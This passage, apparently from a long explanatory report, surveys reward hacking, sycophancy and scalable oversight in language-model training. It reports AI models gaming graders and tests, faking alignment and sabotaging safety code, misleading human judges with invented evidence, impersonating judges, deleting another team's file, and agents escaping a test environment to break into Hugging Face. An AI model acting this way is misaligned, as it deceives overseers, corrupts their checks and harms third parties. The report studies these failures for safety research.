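In the second case, 99.999% of the policy's answers are no better or worse than before, but the average reward has risen by 10 points. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, without its true quality improving, so a KL penalty can't prevent this. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, producing answers with a 1,000-point error 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000, which the penalty would rule out.

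But they also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty enough can raise true quality to any level. They acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. Padding is one example, because the error grows with a feature that the policy controls.

Current reward models probably don't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a language model, the larger one's scores looked roughly like a bell curve. They then searched automatically for token strings with unusually high scores. If a policy used the best string 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by about 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Best-of-n would reach the same divergence by choosing from about 1.7 million answers.

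Setting upper and lower limits on the reward also rules out heavy tails. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 already has these limits, but the "python" policy collapsed under that kind of reward. Limits stop a rare hack from outweighing everything else, but they don't prevent a hack that the policy can use on every question.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, millions of people used an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, whose training had rewarded the wrong thing. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes responses aimed at pleasing users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger or urging them to act on impulse.

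OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The GPT-4o update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

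Adding a useful extra signal can make training reward the wrong answer. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, the honest answer averages 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery. The honest answer wins only if the primary signal has more than 60% of the weight. The users' ratings may still be right about most other answers.

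The tests before release missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The trial was a poor check on this reward because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A policy that had learned to win approval at the expense of honesty would do well on both the reward and the trial.

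OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trial results look good.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can also lead to misbehaviour that was never rewarded, unlike the sycophancy that thumbs-up ratings had encouraged. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims and cooperate with malicious users. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage that code about 12% of the time.

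After ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the model had been generalising from the idea that it was doing something forbidden. Because the researchers had supplied the cheats themselves, the experiment is better evidence of what reward hacking can lead to than of how often this happens.

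Anthropic returned to the subject in August 2026. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), its study found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe the misalignment was. It has since worked to repair or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, but says reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

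Part of the difficulty may be that some models learn about the grader as well as the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late training version of an OpenAI model that was asked for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one coding style, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style its graders reward than the second copy does. If the first copy uses that style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in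 the graders' favour. Comparing two copies helps separate an interest in the grader from a general tendency to use whatever style the documents mention.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap grew during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively flat. What the documents had taught about rewards also had much more effect on whether the late version broke a promise to a supervisor in order to finish a task than on whether the early version did. To check the method, the researchers tested an open model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

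This doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of training on checkable rewards. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after such training. It differs from o3 in too many ways to say why the results were different.

### Judges that let cheats through

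A language-model judge gives a policy more to exploit than a fixed test does, because the judge reads whatever the policy writes. The proof verifier that could earn full reward by inventing faults exploited a rule for scoring its reports. In 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues described a policy that exploited how the judge read its answers. Their judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model, compared each answer with the correct one. During training, the policy's answers shrank to a few words such as "Thought process:", with no solution, and the judge marked many of them correct.

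Checking for such failures by hand is slow, and Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both people and language-model judges can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent has used one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, though they may still find others.

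A judge that catches a cheat may not stop it from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty, and 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still went on to cheat.

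The habit carried over to new tasks. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. None of this involved training, but training on such attempts with the same visible tests as the reward would reinforce the cheats that passed.

Cheating also makes high scores harder to interpret. AISI, a British government body that tests AI models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. A model that appears to have solved a hard task may instead have exploited a flaw in it. Comparisons with human experts that rely on automatic scoring can overstate how far a model has surpassed them, unless someone checks how the model got its score.

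### How much do current agents cheat?

In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test repeats each variant five times and counts tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of a goal, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

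| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

InternetUA reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places. Very capable models can clearly have low rates, so reward hacking on this scale isn't an unavoidable result of strong performance. The figures don't show what causes the differences. A model might cheat because its training environments rewarded cheating, because its later safety training was weak, or because it misunderstood the boundaries. Google DeepMind's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer alone doesn't explain much. A low average over 25 scenarios doesn't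 rule out serious cases elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to stop before the true reward falls. In the best-of-n example, choosing from 16 answers gives 90% of the greatest possible gain, so a developer who stops well short of the peak loses little. The peak is harder to find outside an experiment like Gao's, because the proxy reward keeps rising after quality begins to fall, and a developer can detect the fall only with fresh human judgments or another independent measure.

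A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that it let policies earn more proxy reward at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve their true reward at that divergence. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. The penalty may still be useful for stopping training automatically, but in their experiments it didn't raise the highest true reward that policies reached.

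### Several reward models at once

If reward models make different mistakes, developers can train several and use the lowest score. Suppose five models score a padded answer 9, 1, 2, 0 and 1, and all score a good answer between 3 and 4. The padded answer gets 0 and the good one gets at least 3, so the policy gains nothing from producing an answer that only one model overrates.

Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a gold reward model like Gao's. With best-of-n, cautious scoring nearly eliminated over-optimisation and improved the final true reward by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, it reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without any loss of performance. The improvement depends on the models giving different scores. In the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that some kinds of reward hacking survive because all the models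 in the group make similar mistakes. For instance, reward models trained on the same labellers' judgements are likely to share a bias towards longer answers.

### New comparisons on the current policy

Collecting new comparisons from the improved policy addresses the decline more directly, since the reward model then trains on the kind of output it has to score. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the true reward rises by

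β × d × log k

With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the policy peaks at about 1.4 at d = 2.7 when trained against a single reward model. Covering the same distance in four stages would give about 3.2. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become too short. In the simulations of repeated RLHF discussed earlier, improvement began to level off after three rounds, so the real benefit probably runs out sooner than the formula implies. New comparisons also leave α unchanged, so they don't recover the gain lost to ordinary noise.

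*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to update the reward model without new human labels, which are expensive. As the policy trains, the reward model also learns to predict the average score for each prompt. It treats answers that score clearly above that average as good examples and those clearly below it as bad ones, then trains on the contrast. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. The win rate of policies trained with it rose from 51.7% to 54.2% on one test of general requests and from 30.2% to 33.9% on another.

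These gains are small, and the method can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. The model supplies its own labels, so if it strongly overrates padded answers, it will count them as good examples and may come to overrate them more. New human comparisons could correct this because people might prefer the shorter answer.

### Tests that stay out of training

A separate test can reveal that a reward has gone wrong if the test measures something the reward doesn't. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update failed to catch the problem partly because it relied on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. Anthropic has added a security exercise that an agent can complete only by breaking the rules.

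Using such a test during training would make it another target for the model to optimise. Developers can still use it to decide when to stop training, which environments to repair and whether to release a model, but repeated choices also favour models that happen to do well on the test. Keeping the questions secret may not make the test reliable if a model adjusts its behaviour to what it expects a grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model could score well on an alignment test because it recognises that good behaviour earns points there, and then behave differently where it expects no grader.

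## What happens when people can no longer judge the work?

New human comparisons can correct a reward model that scores padding or flattery too highly, as long as people can tell which output is better. This gets harder as a policy improves, because its work gets longer and more technical and its remaining mistakes are harder to find. Judges with limited time then approve work that looks right, whether or not it is, and a reward model trained on their choices gives such work high scores too.

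Suppose a policy gives right, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and its reward for each kind is the share that judges approve. With β at 0.2, the formula for the ideal RLHF policy gives these results:

| Kind of answer | Judges approve | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Obviously wrong | 20% | 40% | 2% |
| Subtly wrong | 80% | 10% | 11% |

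Training makes the policy much more accurate, but it also removes most of the mistakes judges could spot, so they now approve 70% of the remaining wrong answers, up from 32%. The result is worse on a harder task. If the policy starts with 5% right, 85% obviously wrong and 10% subtly wrong answers, training raises the share of right answers to 37% and of subtly wrong ones to 44%.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

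*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real judges. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write tests and run it. The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, and the ten programming evaluators were students with Python experience. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

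For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

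| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | Mistaken verdicts, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The rates for wrong answers cover the same questions before and after training, because they include only those the model got wrong both times. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

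After RLHF, the reading model invented more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of those tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so they hadn't become careless.

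When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward was the cause. But the models had only 7 billion parameters, and the judges had only three minutes, which isn't enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The study therefore shows what happens when judges can't check everything. People with more time would probably have caught more errors.

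*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in chatbot answers. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test about products for sale, it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and true but misleading statements.

### Can a strong model learn more than its judges know?

A model trained on flawed judgments doesn't have to copy every flaw. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by using a small model in place of human judges and a large one in place of a superhuman model:

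1. They trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

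The student is the large model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the score of a copy of it trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every test. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, a GPT-4 model supervised by a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to more than 40% when the two models were closer in ability.

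For reward models, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2. In the example above, a PGR of 0.1 would put the student at 63%. The reward model test is the most relevant of the three, because developers would use the resulting reward model to train a policy. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further advances.

The students could beat their supervisors because they had already learned from their original training data much of what the tasks required, so the weak labels were mainly needed to show them which task to do. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But a student with unlimited data would learn to predict the supervisor's labels exactly, mistakes included, and its PGR would fall to 0. When the gap in ability was large, reward models often began to get worse within the first pass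 through the data.

One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the weakest supervisor trained the strongest student. No method worked in every setting.

The comparison with people may also be too favourable. The large models were trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text exists for superhuman work. Future models will also have been trained on many examples of human mistakes, so they may copy human judges' errors more easily than the large models copied a small model's.

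### Weak supervision since 2023

Theory supports the concern about copying. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and warns against training too long on the supervisor's labels.

Good results on familiar data can also be misleading. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, the "students", on one set of preferences labelled by weak "supervisors", then tested them on other preference datasets of the same broad kind. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the original data but by only 0.52 on another dataset. Keeping the student's internal representations close to those of the original model helped, raising its lead on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 points to 4.41 in one case, but in another the student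 was still 2.61 points worse than its supervisor.

Their results also show a weakness in the PGR. One student scored 1,537.5%, which can happen only when the supervisor is so close to the ceiling that a tiny improvement is many times the gap between them.

The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, which cost about $18,000, and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but worsened results on code.

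The success didn't carry over to a production model. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so this is weak evidence that the approach can't work at scale. A more basic problem is that the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against correct labels. Developers won't have such labels for work that nobody can judge, so they would have to rely on methods that transfer from other tasks. Some agents also avoided the task they were meant to solve. On mathematics, one ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose the most common answer. Anthropic disqualified entries of this kind.

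### Critiques that help people find flaws

Developers can also help people judge the work instead of hoping the model will generalise past their mistakes. A simple way is to have a model point out possible flaws for people to confirm.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. Some labellers saw eight model-written critiques of each summary, while others worked alone. In summaries that people had written to be misleading, assisted labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labellers. About the same share of each group's criticisms were valid (71% and 73%).

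Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise improved faster. This is encouraging only if a model can explain the flaws it can detect. To check, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities:

- **Producing:** the average quality of the model's answers.
- **Recognising:** the average quality when the model picks the better of two answers, using its own estimate of whether each has flaws.
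- **Explaining:** the average quality when the choice between two answers depends on how serious a flaw the model can point out in each, as judged by a person.

Suppose a model's answers score 5.0 out of 7, rising to 5.5 when the model selects them using its own judgment and to 5.2 when people select them using its critiques. The critiques then give people 0.2 of the 0.5 points that the model's own judgment could add. On summaries, models were better at recognising flaws than explaining them, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew. On simple addition they were better at explaining flaws, so the gap depends on the task. Where models recognise flaws better than they explain them, a policy can learn to avoid or exploit flaws that its critiques leave out.

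Two years later, OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and then rated critiques of those answers. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. For bugs ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

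CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged one of these answers, a second contractor who saw the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors did this for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of critiques, because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

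CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the improved judgments produces a better policy, because it would have cost too much. They warn that critic models could introduce consistent biases, which a policy might learn to exploit during training.

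Newer checkers still miss many mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a checker looked for mistakes in published AI papers. People confirmed that 83% of the mistakes it reported were real, but it found only 60% of the mistakes researchers had planted. People are also an unreliable safeguard against a faulty AI judge. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they recognised an error, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

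### Debate between models

A single critic can mislead a judge with no one to rebut it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that each side will expose the other's false claims, and that the judge will find it easier to follow these objections than to solve the problem alone.

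Early trials of debate had mixed results. Short debates about stories did not make people more accurate. Debate helped when only the debaters could read the story, but perhaps only because the debaters supplied missing information. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, the benefit was inconsistent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

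The improvement is statistically significant, but guessing the second time would have raised people's accuracy to 50%. After the debate, they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Their accuracy on related questions that the debate had not covered rose by about 8 points, which was not significant. Groups did better with weighted voting, reaching 65.3%. When similar language models discussed their verdicts in a group, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in more varied groups.

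Individual language models did not benefit consistently from reading debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, one model solved a coding or logic problem and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. This helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, and a single critique provided nearly all of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a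 rule, but the two conditions are easy to test before training.

### Training against a critic

Judging a fixed set of answers is easier than judging a policy that learns to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with a smaller, frozen Gemini model as the judge. The Flash model also played the critic, which argued that a solution was wrong. If six of the judge's eight votes accepted the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

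| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only about 67% of these problems itself, and even without a critic it trained a policy that solved more. But that policy's accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the extra 2 points, because developers without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop training.

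Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations and made false accusations. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think critics will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

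A separate test used correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the right verdict. OpenAI found a similar gap between recognising and explaining in 2022.

### Breaking work into parts

Another approach is to divide a task into pieces that people can check. Someone who doesn't have time to read a long book can compare a summary of one chapter with that chapter, and then check whether the summary of the book follows from the chapter summaries. A formal proof is the ideal case, because it is valid if every step is valid.

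Few other tasks are so easy to divide. Suppose people catch 90% of the errors within parts of a program, but a third of its serious errors arise from how the parts interact. Checking each part separately would catch only 60% of the serious errors. Training can also make work harder to divide. For example, RLHF led the programming model to write fewer separate functions.

There is little direct evidence on whether splitting helps. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a related trial on court cases in which reviewers check a list of separate requirements, such as whether the documents show who owns a debt. An AI assistant that cited its evidence raised the reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24% to 34%. But reviewers worked through the requirements both with and without the assistant, so the gain doesn't show how much the splitting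 helped.

People and AI can also divide work by difficulty, with the AI deciding the cases it is confident about and people handling the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters were significantly more accurate than an AI fact-checker on the claims the AI was less sure about. This arrangement makes good use of people, but they never see the mistakes the AI is confident about.

### Can assisted judging keep up?

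Optimists expect better models to be better at helping people judge work. McAleese and colleagues note that critic models will keep improving while human intelligence will not, and call their critics "a promising start". The 2022 finding that larger models write better critiques supports this view, as does the critic that kept the mathematics policy accurate.

The opposing argument is that training will favour whatever errors remain undetected, however good the assistance. This extends John Wentworth's point about hidden flaws in products. A critic built from the same model as the policy may also share its blind spots. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues on four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the gap widened.

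Both sides can be partly right. In the example at the start of this section, suppose assistance halves the approval rate for four fifths of the subtly wrong answers, from 80% to 40%, and doesn't change it for the rest. Assistance then raises accuracy after training from 87% to 94%. But the errors it can't expose grow from 4% of wrong answers before training to 39% afterwards. Whether this is acceptable depends on how harmful those errors are, and on whether they are easier for the policy to produce than correct work.

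A decisive experiment would train policies with and without assistance for the judges, on tasks whose correct answers the researchers know but keep hidden. It would measure how often judges approve errors the policies have learned to make, rather than planted errors, which may be easier to spot. It would then repeat the test with increasingly capable policies and the same judges. If false approvals stayed low as the gap widened and training continued, the optimists' case would be much stronger. If they rose even with the best assistance, policies would be learning to make errors that judges can't detect despite the help. The DeepMind experiment comes closest to this design, but its judge was a language model and its tasks had a single correct answer. A version with human judges would need harder tasks, such as large programs or research, that experts could later check without a time limit.

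## Is the training signal what holds models back?

Better critics and tests can keep a training signal accurate for longer, but this improves a model only if the signal is what limits it. Linus Lee's claim implies that it usually is, and that a model that reaches human level at a task and stays there lacks a good enough measure of "better". Other researchers point to different limits: the base model may never produce anything worth rewarding, practice may require too many resources, or nobody may know what to reward.

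### The case for the signal

Some of AI's clearest victories over people came in board games, where the rules determine the result. Reinforcement learning later made large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. Wei concludes from the history of deep learning that people can optimise virtually anything they can measure.

That pattern is suggestive, but mathematics and code also have many human-written examples and are easy to practise. Experiments that change only the training signal are better evidence. In Breakout, T-REX far outscored a policy that copied the same demonstrations, and the open models in the persuasion experiments gained much more from a reward model than from copying.

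*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that at first produced a target output only about 0.5% of the time. Training with a sparse reward, given only for complete success, failed. A dense reward, which also gave credit for progress towards the target, raised the rate to nearly 50%. A dense reward can therefore teach a model that almost never succeeds at first, but designing one requires knowing which intermediate steps to reward, and nobody knows those steps for an unsolved problem.

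Progress on tasks that are hard to check also weakens the case that the training signal holds models back. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that AI is improving quickly at these tasks too and is only a couple of years behind where it is on checkable ones. Todd's examples include a benchmark of over a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly. Todd explains the progress by arguing that checkability is a matter of degree and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. If so, a weak training signal delays progress but doesn't stop it.

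### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The best-known challenge comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training on checkable rewards, using a measure called pass@k. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

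pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, then after training solve the first 80% of the time and the second never. Its average accuracy on a single attempt would rise from 5.5% to 40%. But with 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve the first problem and have a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 would be about 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

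Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made the model more reliable at finding solutions the base model could already produce. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did extend what it could solve.

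Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely solved. The model reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 school-level problems and on five of the six AIME problems they could judge. These samples are small, but guessing can't easily explain the programming results, because a guessed program almost never passes all its tests.

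Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested much longer training in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and periodically reset the reference model so that the KL penalty didn't halt progress. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, but on some mathematics benchmarks the range of problems the model could solve still narrowed.

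A later experiment shows how small the change from training can be. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They had the base model write answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. In a separate test, just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%.

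So the base model could write almost all of a good answer, but it couldn't make the remaining choices by itself. When it used its own first choice at those positions, after the same opening word, it reached only 14.7%. Sharpening its whole distribution towards answers that were already probable did not help on these problems.

### When small improvements become a new ability

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. Training has then made a task that was impossible in practice feasible by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

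Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, uses this distinction to reconcile the conflicting results. Qu asks whether the base model ever produces a full solution within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each part separately. This gives three cases:

- **Amplification:** full solutions sometimes appear, and training makes them common.
- **Composition-limited:** the model has the parts but doesn't put them together.
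- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks some of the parts.

Yue's results fit the first case. A dense reward or a sequence of easier problems could help in the second, but the third looks much harder. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models trained on basic data-structure skills transferred them only weakly to a structure that also needed an unfamiliar operation, splitting points along a chosen dimension.

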